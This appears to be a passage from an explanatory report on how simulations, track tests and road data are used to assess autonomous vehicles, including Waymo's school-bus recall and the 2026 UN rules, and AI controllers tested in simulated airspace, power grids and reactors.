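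The saving comes with a risk, because the method is less likely to turn up a failure in a situation testers thought safe, and one such failure can overturn the whole result. The other 5,000 runs are ordinary cut-ins, each with a weight of about 2. If the car crashes in just one of them, the estimate jumps from two per million to about 202 per million. The method works well when testers already know where the danger lies. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes how testers can draw from a mixture of distributions to cover every known cluster of dangerous situations, but this does not cover the unknown ones.

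The estimate also depends on p. If close cut-ins happen one time in 2,000 on real roads, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and extra runs won't reveal the mistake.

To choose q, testers need some idea of what is dangerous for a car they haven't tested yet. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) starts with surrogate models of the car, then corrects for how they differ from the real car. Crashes are so rare in natural traffic that a learning program gets almost nothing to learn from, so the method concentrates the learning on critical moments where the surrogates and the real car differ most in safety.

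### Checking the simulator on a track

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same scenarios on a test track, but a simple rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose a car crashes into a dummy in 5 of 100 track scenarios. A simulator that never produced a crash would agree with the track 95% of the time but miss all five crashes. Engineers learn more if they count the crashes separately and compare speeds and distances as well as outcomes.

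Small model cars are a cheaper way to test driving software with real wheels and motors, but they have the same scaling problems as the reactor rigs. The full-size car in the earlier braking example stopped from 20 metres per second in 29 metres. A one-tenth-scale car on a surface with the same friction stops in a tenth of that distance if it starts at 6.3 metres per second, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Events then take about a third as long, so a computer delay of half a second in the large car has to shrink to 0.16 seconds in the small one. The model car's sensors are also only a few centimetres above the road. Model cars are reasonable for testing how software plans a route or coordinates several vehicles, but they are a poor guide to what a full-size car's sensors would detect.

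### The road record

Waymo's cars have now driven far enough for researchers to compare some of their crash rates with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2024 comparison by a team including Kusano, one of the Waymo researchers behind the Chandler study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) adds a comparison of insurance claims.

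| Waymo miles | Measure | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the police | 55% |
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 80% |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 88% |
| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 92% |

Waymo's reductions in claims are 86% and 90% even compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. But the results count claims for damage to other people, which usually depend on who was at fault, so they are weaker evidence about crashes in which somebody else ran into a Waymo.

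A 2025 study extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This fits the Chandler simulations, in which the system avoided every crash that the original driver had initiated. The road data only loosely confirm the simulations, because the simulations covered fatal crashes and most of the crashes in the road data were minor.

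Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, and at the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about two deaths over that distance.

Choosing a fair human benchmark is also difficult. Kusano and colleagues had to correct for the type of road and vehicle, and for crashes that people never report. A crash rate averaged over tens of millions of miles covers many versions of the software, so it can stay low even when one version introduces a new fault.

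### Stopped school buses

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. The next month, Waymo released a software version that made some of its cars drive past school buses while children might be getting on or off. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out.

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

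Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report of a car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo told Insurance Journal that the car had approached from an angle where the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault.

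That fault doesn't account for all the incidents. Cameras on buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded 20 violations by early December, starting in the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. By Waymo's count, the fault could explain at most 12 of them. The count from Atlanta's schools starts in May, before the August release.

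Violations also continued after the fix. Austin's school district complained of five that followed a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, but some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. That delay is harder to use as an excuse for the violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating its cars while children were travelling to and from school, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the company refused.

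In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. In the School Transportation News article *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, a district official called the session a test of the software and said that two or three more violations followed. Waymo described it as collecting data on light patterns, so the company may never have intended it to prove that the fix worked.

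The January incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

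Judging whether Waymo is any worse than those drivers requires the number of violations per stopped school bus encountered, and in December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its vehicles had met one. Austin has issued more than 7,000 tickets for passing buses, and Waymo had received 24 by mid-January, but these totals aren't a fair comparison because Waymo has far fewer cars than Austin has drivers. The district's police say that about 98% of ticketed drivers don't get a second ticket in the same semester. Comparing Waymo with those individuals is also unfair, because its whole fleet shares one driving system and covers far more ground than any one person.

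On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

### Why testing did not catch it

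The recall filing explains how the software went wrong but not how the fault got through testing. It doesn't say whether the tests of the August release included stopped school buses, and it calls the validation of the fix "successful" without describing it. NHTSA asked for this information in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which requires Waymo to describe every related test and simulation and the criteria it used to judge safety.

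The fault was probably not too rare to find in simulation. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week. If the figure was 2,000 in the autumn, the cars met about 18,000 stopped buses in the nine weeks before the fix was complete. Twelve citations would then mean one citation per 1,500 encounters. By the 3/p rule, a tester would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once in 4,500 realistic simulated encounters. The number needed would be higher if the cars met more buses each week, and lower if some violations were not caught on camera. A simulator could run enough encounters in either case.

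The way Waymo scored its tests may have mattered more. In the replay method described in 2020, engineers check whether the simulated car overlaps with another road user. A car that drives past a stopped bus without touching anyone would pass that check. Collision statistics from the road would also miss the fault, since no collisions resulted. To catch it, a test has to check whether the car obeyed the law as well as whether it hit anything. Waymo may have had such tests, but the filing doesn't mention them.

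The fault also came from the interaction between an old software feature for making way for buses and a new prediction method. The old feature had caused no known trouble of this kind, and the new method may well have been better on average. Similarly, Boeing's angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, but a change elsewhere made their errors dangerous. In both cases, testing the changed part alone would not have revealed the problem.

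Even a thorough simulation of the driving software would have missed what happened on 12 January if its designers had assumed that remote assistants always answer correctly. The assistants are part of the system, so a simulation has to include assistants who misread a video image, just as the designers of ACAS X had to include pilots who respond late.

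## The 2026 UN rules: proving that a driving simulation can be trusted

New United Nations rules on driverless vehicles require manufacturers to provide much more evidence than Waymo gave in its school bus recall filing, including evidence that their simulations can be trusted. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

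### Two regulations for two treaties

The forum adopted two closely related texts because its members belong to two different treaties.

UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement between countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which doesn't match the formal notice for this regulation.

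GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the other text as Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, and it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member country should start a national process to adopt all or part of it. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. American manufacturers currently certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates if a defect appears later. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), China told a UN meeting that its national rules would build on the global text and add more detail.

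### What manufacturers have to show

Both texts require a safety management system, the manufacturer's process for finding hazards and controlling changes from development until the vehicles leave service. Auditors check this system. The manufacturer also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. The supporting evidence has to come from simulations, track tests and driving on real roads. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report serious incidents.

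The tests cover ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures of the vehicle's own parts. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out part failures. The vehicle also has to obey traffic rules, so checking only for collisions isn't enough.

The rules contain few fixed tests. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Much therefore depends on the judgement of whoever assesses the evidence, and simulations are the hardest part to assess.

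### What makes a simulation credible

The global regulation has a section on the credibility of simulation toolchains, which are sets of connected programs that imitate the vehicle, its sensors and the surrounding traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would make manufacturers document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, notes that the section even covers the qualifications of individual people who work on a toolchain.

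Under the draft, authorities would judge for themselves whether the test environments were suitable and could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

UN experts are also writing a guidance document that explains the rules with examples but adds no duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027. By then, Regulation No. 185 will probably have been in force for over a month. Some countries wanted the guidance sooner, but others feared that a new timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

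The European Union has had similar rules since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles and includes criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains". *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), published through the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives guidance on the regulation. Its 30-page appendix on simulation covers how to manage, describe, verify and validate the toolchain and assess its overall credibility, with 11 pages on validation. Following the guidance is one accepted way to comply, but a manufacturer may use another.

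### A pedestrian behind a parked van

To illustrate these steps, suppose a manufacturer wants to show that its driverless shuttle will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. It can stage a few dozen crossings on a track with a dummy, but it needs a simulation to cover the thousands of combinations of speed, distance and road surface it wants to test.

The manufacturer first states the simulation's purpose, which is to predict how far the shuttle travels before stopping once a pedestrian becomes visible. The simulation covers adults and children on foot, in daylight, on dry and wet roads, at shuttle speeds of up to 10 metres per second. It doesn't cover darkness, snow or cyclists. An annex to the draft UN regulation lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so the manufacturer will need other evidence about dogs.

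The manufacturer records which versions of the driving software, vehicle model and sensor model produced each result, and where the data on the brakes and cameras came from. If it later fits a different camera, it can see which results depended on the old one. The EU regulation also provides for an identification number for the approved driving software, which can help an authority check that the simulation used the same software as the vehicles on the road. The manufacturer must also show that its staff are competent, because somebody who doesn't understand the sensor model may set up a scenario wrongly and not notice.

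Verification comes next. The simulation assumes that the shuttle takes 0.5 seconds to start braking and then slows by 5 metres per second every second. From 10 metres per second, it should travel 5 metres before it brakes and 10 metres while braking, or 15 metres in total. The program updates the shuttle's position ten times a second, using the speed at the start of each interval, and gets 15.5 metres. With a hundred updates a second, it gets 15.05 metres. The extra half-metre was therefore an error in the calculation.

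On the track, the shuttle stops from 10 metres per second in exactly 15 metres, the same distance as in the simulation. The instruments show that it took 0.7 seconds to start braking and then slowed by 6.25 metres per second every second. The simulated shuttle started braking too soon and braked too gently, and at this speed the two errors cancel. A report that gave only the stopping distance would therefore make the simulation look excellent.

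At lower speeds they don't. When braking from 5 metres per second, the simulated shuttle stops in 5 metres, but the real one needs 5.5. If a child appears 5.2 metres ahead, the simulated shuttle stops in time and the real one hits her at about 2 metres per second. The NRC's reviewers ask for comparisons of every important measurement in a reactor simulation for the same reason.

After the engineers correct both figures, they need new track runs, because the old runs can't be used to independently check a model just adjusted to fit them.

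In the new runs, the delay varies between 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, and the braking between 5.5 and 7 metres per second every second. From 10 metres per second, the shuttle could therefore need between 13.1 and 17.1 metres to stop, so the manufacturer can't claim that the shuttle always stops for a pedestrian 15 metres away. The manufacturer could claim this for 17.1 metres if the ranges cover every condition within the simulation's scope, or it could make the shuttle drive more slowly past parked vans.

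The authority may then run its own confirmatory tests. Under the amendment proposed in June, the detailed rules for track tests apply when somebody conducts or requires them, which suggests such tests aren't automatic. An authority would learn most by choosing a case the manufacturer hadn't tried, such as 7 metres per second, and asking for the prediction before the test. At that speed, the corrected simulation predicts between 7.7 and 10.1 metres.

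Suppose the dummy appears 15 metres ahead and the shuttle stops after 12. The shuttle passes because it didn't touch the dummy, but the simulation fails. An authority that recorded only whether there was a collision would miss the simulation's failure. By the 3/p rule, even 20 crossings without a collision would show only that the shuttle hits fewer than about 15% of such pedestrians. Confirmatory tests can expose a bad simulation, even though there are too few of them to prove that a vehicle is safe.

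The dummy is also a proxy for a real pedestrian. It crosses at a steady speed, while a person may freeze or turn back. Driving on real roads can show how people behave, but it will rarely produce a crossing as dangerous as the one on the track.

### European targets and the 2026 amendment

The EU regulation suggests an overall safety rate of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Ciuffo and colleagues stress that this is only an example and that manufacturers may choose another measure if they can justify it. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating that rate on the road would take 30 million hours without a death. The EU's scheme for small production runs allows 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year. Running day and night, that many vehicles would take about 2.3 years to cover those hours, but the manufacturer needs approval before it can put them on the road.

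The EU and the UN also describe the required level of safety differently. In the EU, a risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services. The UN rules require driving "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The UN standard is probably stricter, because ordinary traffic includes drunk and tired drivers. The difference may be small in practice, since the EU regulation also calls for manufacturers to consider data on careful drivers where they exist.

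In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the EU rules to prepare for unlimited production of vehicles that park themselves. In the general assessment rules, it changed only a diagram and a paragraph about suppliers, so the existing simulation criteria stayed the same.

The amendment adds a list of test scenarios for self-parking vehicles, which may travel at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. In one, a moving object crosses in front of the vehicle, sometimes after being hidden from view. In another, testers put an object in the vehicle's path at up to eight kinds of location, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can request more scenarios.

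Some of these tests use the "smallest relevant object", which the amendment defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies the object's size. Read literally, this would allow a manufacturer whose system can't detect toddlers to test it with a larger dummy. An authority can prevent this by adding a scenario with a smaller dummy, but only if it notices the problem.

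### Who checks the evidence

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global regulation but called its simulation rules "extremely prescriptive" because they regulate staff and internal processes. It also said that the rules give no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer can't tell when it has tested enough. Both complaints are fair. The rules specify in detail what a manufacturer must document but not how accurate its simulation must be, so one authority could accept the shuttle's half-metre error and another could reject it.

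The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) agrees with the industry that the comparison with a careful human driver needs objective criteria. In Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica crash, for example, the result depended on the model driver's approach speed.

The two groups disagree about who should check the evidence. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle administrators in North America, also wants outside experts to review safety cases. It asks NHTSA to clarify the minimum standards for validating simulations and to make manufacturers publish summaries of their safety cases.

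The shuttle example supports the case for independent review. The manufacturer built the simulation, ran the track tests and wrote the comparison. An authority that read only the summary would see two matching stopping distances, but it would need the measured delay and braking to discover that the match was a coincidence.

The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to assess such systems across the full range of complex road situations, but a shortage of qualified people is a reason to train more. It also argues that any review of a company's processes depends on the reviewer's judgement. But the manufacturer's own engineers use judgement too, and they have an interest in the result.

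Expertise matters especially under the 1958 agreement, because one country's approval can put vehicles on another country's roads. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements in Regulation No. 185 also apply to authorities that receive approvals from abroad. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they apply only to authorities that grant approvals. Countries that accept an approval therefore don't have to build up the same expertise, but they may not notice if the assessment behind it was poor. Within the EU, member states keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic.

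Monitoring could reveal some mistakes that assessors miss. If a simulation predicts one emergency stop per thousand kilometres and the vehicles make ten, either the simulated traffic or the simulated vehicle is wrong. Authorities can make this comparison only if they know how far the vehicles have driven. Consumer Reports therefore wants manufacturers to report distance as well as crashes. It also wants them to report the use of remote assistance, which contributed to one of Waymo's school bus violations.

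### Why the rules contain so few numbers

The best argument for leaving accuracy thresholds open is that the acceptable error depends on the use. An error of half a metre matters when a child appears 5.2 metres ahead of a shuttle, but hardly matters when a lorry has 100 metres to stop behind a traffic jam. A single limit would be too lax for the shuttle or needlessly strict for the lorry. AAMVA prefers rules about what a vehicle must achieve to rules about its design, and the Alliance wants the validation requirements to reflect the variety of vehicles and conditions.

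Fixed tests also encourage manufacturers to design for them, as Volkswagen did. If a UN rule required a simulation to match track results within 5% in ten published scenarios, a manufacturer could adjust the simulation until it matched in those ten and still know little about its accuracy in others. An authority that chooses its own scenarios can check whether the simulation is accurate beyond those ten.

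The NRC also relies on judgement to decide how much scaling distortion is acceptable in a test rig, but its reviewers can check whether a given error could push the fuel past a fixed temperature limit. The UN rules set no comparable limit, so an assessor has to judge both how large the simulation's error is and how much risk is acceptable.

Manufacturers could supply some of the missing numbers themselves. If the shuttle's manufacturer had to commit to a maximum error before the track tests, it could choose a limit that suited its vehicle but couldn't relax it after seeing the results. Authorities could also compare the limits different manufacturers proposed for similar vehicles.

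UN experts expect to revise both regulations at least twice, with final drafts due by January 2029. By then, authorities should have assessed enough simulations to know whether any common thresholds would be useful.

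## AI controllers tried out in simulated airspace, power grids and reactors

The UN rules require carmakers to show that their driving simulations are accurate enough, but don't specify how accurate they must be. Developers of AI for air traffic control also have to decide how accurate their simulations need to be, with even less official guidance on digital twins.

Air traffic controllers tell pilots when to climb, descend or turn. In the upper airspace over Britain, they must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Software warns them of conflicts, but no system in operation makes the decisions for them, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). The paper comes from Project Bluebird, in which Britain's main air traffic service, NATS, the Alan Turing Institute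 and the University of Exeter are developing AI agents that could make those decisions. Untested agents would not be allowed to direct airliners, so the project built a digital twin of the airspace to test them in.

### What the airspace twin contains

The twin covers the airspace that NATS manages from its London Area Control Centre, between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. The records include flight plans, controllers' instructions, and radar positions about every six seconds (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). NATS divides the airspace into 32 sectors and combines them into 5 to 15 larger ones, depending on traffic.

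A user chooses one or more sectors for an agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. When an aircraft enters a chosen sector, the program starts calculating its flight from the agent's instructions. The agent is given the wind forecast but not the wind that moves the simulated aircraft. A simple model of the pilot delays each instruction, and users can also make the simulated pilot misinterpret instructions.

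Bluebird's system is a digital twin because it represents one particular airspace and takes data from it. The project recently gained access to live data, but *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the software for using it as still in development. Live data would update the aircraft's positions but not the model of how they fly. That model was trained on flights between July and September 2019, and it doesn't yet adjust to an individual aircraft's radar track.

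The twin also includes Medway, a fictional sector that NATS uses to train controllers. Medway has no real traffic, so this part is an ordinary simulation. It imitates the simulator at NATS's training college. The agents took their exams in Medway.

### Predicting a descent

The usual program for predicting flight paths is the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), which EUROCONTROL maintains. It calculates how fast an aircraft climbs or descends from an energy balance. Leaving out corrections for air temperature and changes in speed, the rate is

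dh/dt = (T − D) · V / (m · g)

Here T is the engines' thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is the aircraft's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

A hypothetical 60-tonne airliner flying at 200 metres per second, with drag exceeding thrust by 30 kilonewtons, loses about 2,000 feet a minute and takes ten minutes to descend 20,000 feet. If drag exceeds thrust by 33 kilonewtons instead, the airliner levels off 54 seconds sooner and about 11 kilometres earlier along its route. That is nearly six nautical miles, more than the minimum horizontal separation between aircraft.

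BADA predicts a single path for each type of aircraft. Real aircraft of the same type vary because of their weight, the airline's procedures and the pilot's timing, much of which the controller can't see. The Bluebird team therefore replaced BADA's fixed values for drag and airspeed in descents with curves that vary from flight to flight:

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

μ(h) is the average drag at height h, and each φ is a typical way in which recorded flights differ from that average. One curve might represent extra drag at every height, and another extra drag only near the bottom. The weights α set how much of each curve a flight gets. For each simulated flight, the program draws the weights at random from a distribution fitted to past flights by the same type of aircraft. It does the same for airspeed, then solves the energy equation. Repeating this produces a range of physically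 plausible descents. With all the weights at zero, the program returns a single average prediction, which agents or people can use for planning.

### Eleven claims about accuracy

Keane and colleagues set out an assurance case, which has the same structure as a safety case but argues that the twin is accurate and realistic enough to train and test agents. The case follows the data through four stages, each relying on the one before: the cleaned records, the virtual airspace, the predicted paths and the agents. The table condenses the 11 main claims and gives the evidence that the project's papers offer or plan.

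| Claim | Evidence offered or planned | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The data cover the right airspace and aircraft | Planned checks on coverage, gaps and age | Spotting live traffic outside the covered conditions |
| 2. The data are correct | Radar tracks help to correct mislabelled instructions | Checking live data as they arrive |
| 3. The virtual airspace represents the data | Software tests and version control | Holding patterns and conditional instructions are missing |
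| 4. Replayed flights match the records | Tests that replays run; planned comparisons of position and wind | Errors from using forecast wind with live data |
| 5. Invented traffic scenarios are realistic | GPT-5 passed tests on simple scenarios | Complex requests and resemblance to real traffic |
| 6. The twin matches the college simulator | Replays of trainees' exercises | A few aircraft exceed the error limits |
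| 7. Average predictions match real flights | Smaller errors than BADA for a common airliner | Each other aircraft type and manoeuvre needs its own evidence |
| 8. The predicted spread matches real flights | Comparison with flights kept out of training | No pass mark |
| 9. The link to the agents is reliable | Planned tests of delay and lost messages | Results of those tests |
| 10. Agents can be scored | Safety and efficiency measures, plus exams | Pass marks and how to weigh the measures |
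| 11. Agents can explain their plans | Displays of plans and relevant aircraft | Each agent needs its own check |

Keane and colleagues describe their assurance case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce and the thresholds that evidence has to meet. They don't yet claim that the digital twin is assured for its intended use.

The evidence is strongest for claim 6. Carvell and colleagues took trainees' instructions from 46 runs of three exam exercises, fed them into the twin and compared the resulting flight paths. The average errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile or less horizontally and under 40 feet vertically. College instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half the required separation. Those limits are generous, because two aircraft that should be five nautical miles apart could each be off by 2.5 and end up in the same place. But most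 errors were far smaller, and the team manually checked the few aircraft that exceeded the limits.

For claim 7, the team compared a week of real flights with its own average predictions and with BADA's. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error was 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 1,009 for BADA, and 17 knots in airspeed, compared with 23. This is a substantial improvement, but an error of 566 feet per minute that lasts two minutes puts the aircraft over 1,100 feet from its predicted height, which is more than the required vertical separation. The test week also began on 1 July 2019, within the three months that supplied the training data. Even if the test flights were left out of training, the model was trained on others from the same summer, so flights from another year would have been a harder test.

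To support claim 8, the researchers compared how long simulated and real 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent, across the whole range of descents. The share of aircraft that had levelled off by any given time differed between the two sets by at most about 16 percentage points. Making the sets match would require shifting the times by an average of 32 seconds. The team set no limit for either measure and was guided by whether the distributions looked similar and improved on those from its earlier models. Rare slow descents matter more for safety than typical ones, and two distributions can look alike overall but differ in those rare cases. Keane and colleagues accept that operational use would need stricter limits and a search for ways the system could fail.

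GPT-5 wrote air traffic training scenarios on request, and it met every requirement for those without conflicts after the researchers' program flagged its mistakes. This shows that it can follow instructions about the number of aircraft and routes, but not that the scenarios resemble a real day's traffic.

Assuring the twin separately from the agents may not be enough either. Keane and colleagues assume that the two can be assured separately, but warn that connecting them could produce behaviour that nobody could predict by studying each alone. They also see no clear way to separate the quality of invented scenarios from the quality of agents trained on them.

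### An exam for trainee controllers

Carvell and colleagues tested two agents on the course that NATS gives new trainees. Hawk follows rules that the team wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon searches for the most efficient set of flight paths that meets its safety constraints. Neither agent learned by trial and error, but the project also has agents that learn this way. For them, the twin can run a single sector about 50 times faster than real time.

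Trainee air traffic controllers practise on about 30 exercises and then sit exams they have not seen. The agents' developers could use the practice exercises freely but could not see the exam exercises. In each round, an agent controlled traffic for three half-hour runs while an instructor watched, and a certified assessor then gave the final grades. The agents did not have to talk to pilots on the radio.

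| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessors found that both agents kept the aircraft the required distance apart. The agents failed because trainees must also ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. If one aircraft has to climb through another's height, for example, a controller can clear it to 1,000 feet below the other until their paths have crossed. An agent that clears the full climb because the prediction shows a six-mile gap may get the same result in the simulator. But if the aircraft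 climbs slowly or the radio fails, only the first plan is safe. For Hawk, the assessors listed six failures to ensure separation and one unsafe instruction.

Both agents would have scored perfectly on an automatic count of separation losses. That score would have been weak evidence, because by the 3/p rule an hour and a half without a loss shows only that the rate is below about two an hour. The examiners learned more by judging the agents' methods.

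The instructors' scores contain some error. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. This is far better than chance, but instructors could still disagree about a borderline candidate. They were at least as consistent when scoring agents as when scoring people.

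Hawk's improvement may also overstate its progress. After the first round, its developers read the assessors' reports and changed its rules in response. If both rounds used the same three exercises, the second was not a fully hidden test.

The exam also leaves out the uncertainty the twin was built to represent. The college simulator moves aircraft predictably, so an agent with an accurate copy of its flight model can calculate almost exactly where each aircraft will be. The requirement to ensure separation, the one the agents failed, partly compensates for this.

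Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* that controllers who later watched the agents noticed other weaknesses and often judged them to fall short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk treated two aircraft as a risk to each other because the one behind was faster. But it was only 12 knots faster, so a ten-mile gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to five miles. The controllers could spot this because the display marks relevant aircraft, so the agent's explanation was useful even though its decision was poor.

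### Running a simulated power grid

*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that agents that learn by trial and error can't practise on a real power grid. The French grid operator RTE therefore developed an open simulator, Grid2Op, and a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). The competitions ran every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026).

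The agent's job is to keep power lines from overloading, mainly by changing how they connect. In a hypothetical example, 100 megawatts can reach a city by two routes. The power divides between them in inverse proportion to their reactance, or opposition to alternating current. If route A has a reactance of 1 and route B has 3, A carries 75 megawatts and B carries 25. If each can safely carry only 70, A is overloaded. If A then switched itself off for protection, all 100 megawatts would move to B and overload it too, which is how a blackout spreads. The agent could instead change the connections at a substation so that A's reactance rises to 2. A would then carry 60 megawatts and B 40.

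The first competition used a standard test network with 20 lines, 11 places that consume power and 5 generators. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes agents running this network for several simulated days in five-minute steps. The agents earned points for leaving spare capacity on the lines, and the organisers ranked them on ten secret scenarios. Even if an agent got through all ten, that would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate on such scenarios was below about 26%.

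In 2020, the competition's network grew to 59 lines, 37 places that consume power and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). The organisers' review, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), calls the best agents' behaviour very encouraging and reports successful long sequences of actions even under strong disturbances. But *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) notes that even the best agents failed in more than 30% of the test scenarios. That failure rate is too high to leave a grid to them, though it doesn't show how often they would cause blackouts on a real grid, because competition scenarios may be harder than an ordinary day. The organisers say they want assistants for human operators, not a fully autonomous system.

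The simulator leaves out much of what happens between its five-minute steps. When a line fails, voltages and generator speeds can swing within seconds, and equipment may disconnect before the next step begins. An agent can therefore choose connections that look safe once the flows settle but would fail in the first few seconds. A 59-line network also has far fewer options for an agent to search than a national grid.

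### Keeping a reactor twin up to date

Updating a digital twin of a reactor could mean correcting its estimate of the reactor's present state or correcting the model it uses to predict future states. Suppose power in a small research reactor is growing by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 50 seconds, but the twin's model assumes every 60 seconds. Instruments can keep the displayed power correct from second to second. But if an operator asks what will happen in three minutes, the twin will predict that power will be 20 times as high, when it will actually be 37 times as high. Similarly, an airspace twin with live positions and a flight model from 2019 could show where aircraft are now accurately but be badly wrong about where they will be.

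Using new data to correct the twin's model as well as its estimate of the reactor's state would improve the forecast but make the twin harder to approve, because the NRC's reviewers insist on a program that doesn't change. Keane and colleagues note that guidance from the European and American aviation authorities also treats learning in real time as incompatible with current certification. Engineers could let new data update only the state estimate, then retune the model offline and validate it again before use.

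The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI sorts systems by autonomy, from those that give people insight to those that operate without human intervention. It says more autonomous systems may need closer regulatory scrutiny.

### Training and testing in the same model

Developers often train and test an agent in the same simulator. They usually hold back some scenarios for testing, as L2RPN and Bluebird did, which shows whether the agent has just memorised its training exercises. But the held-back scenarios use the same equations as the training ones, so they can't reveal an error in those equations.

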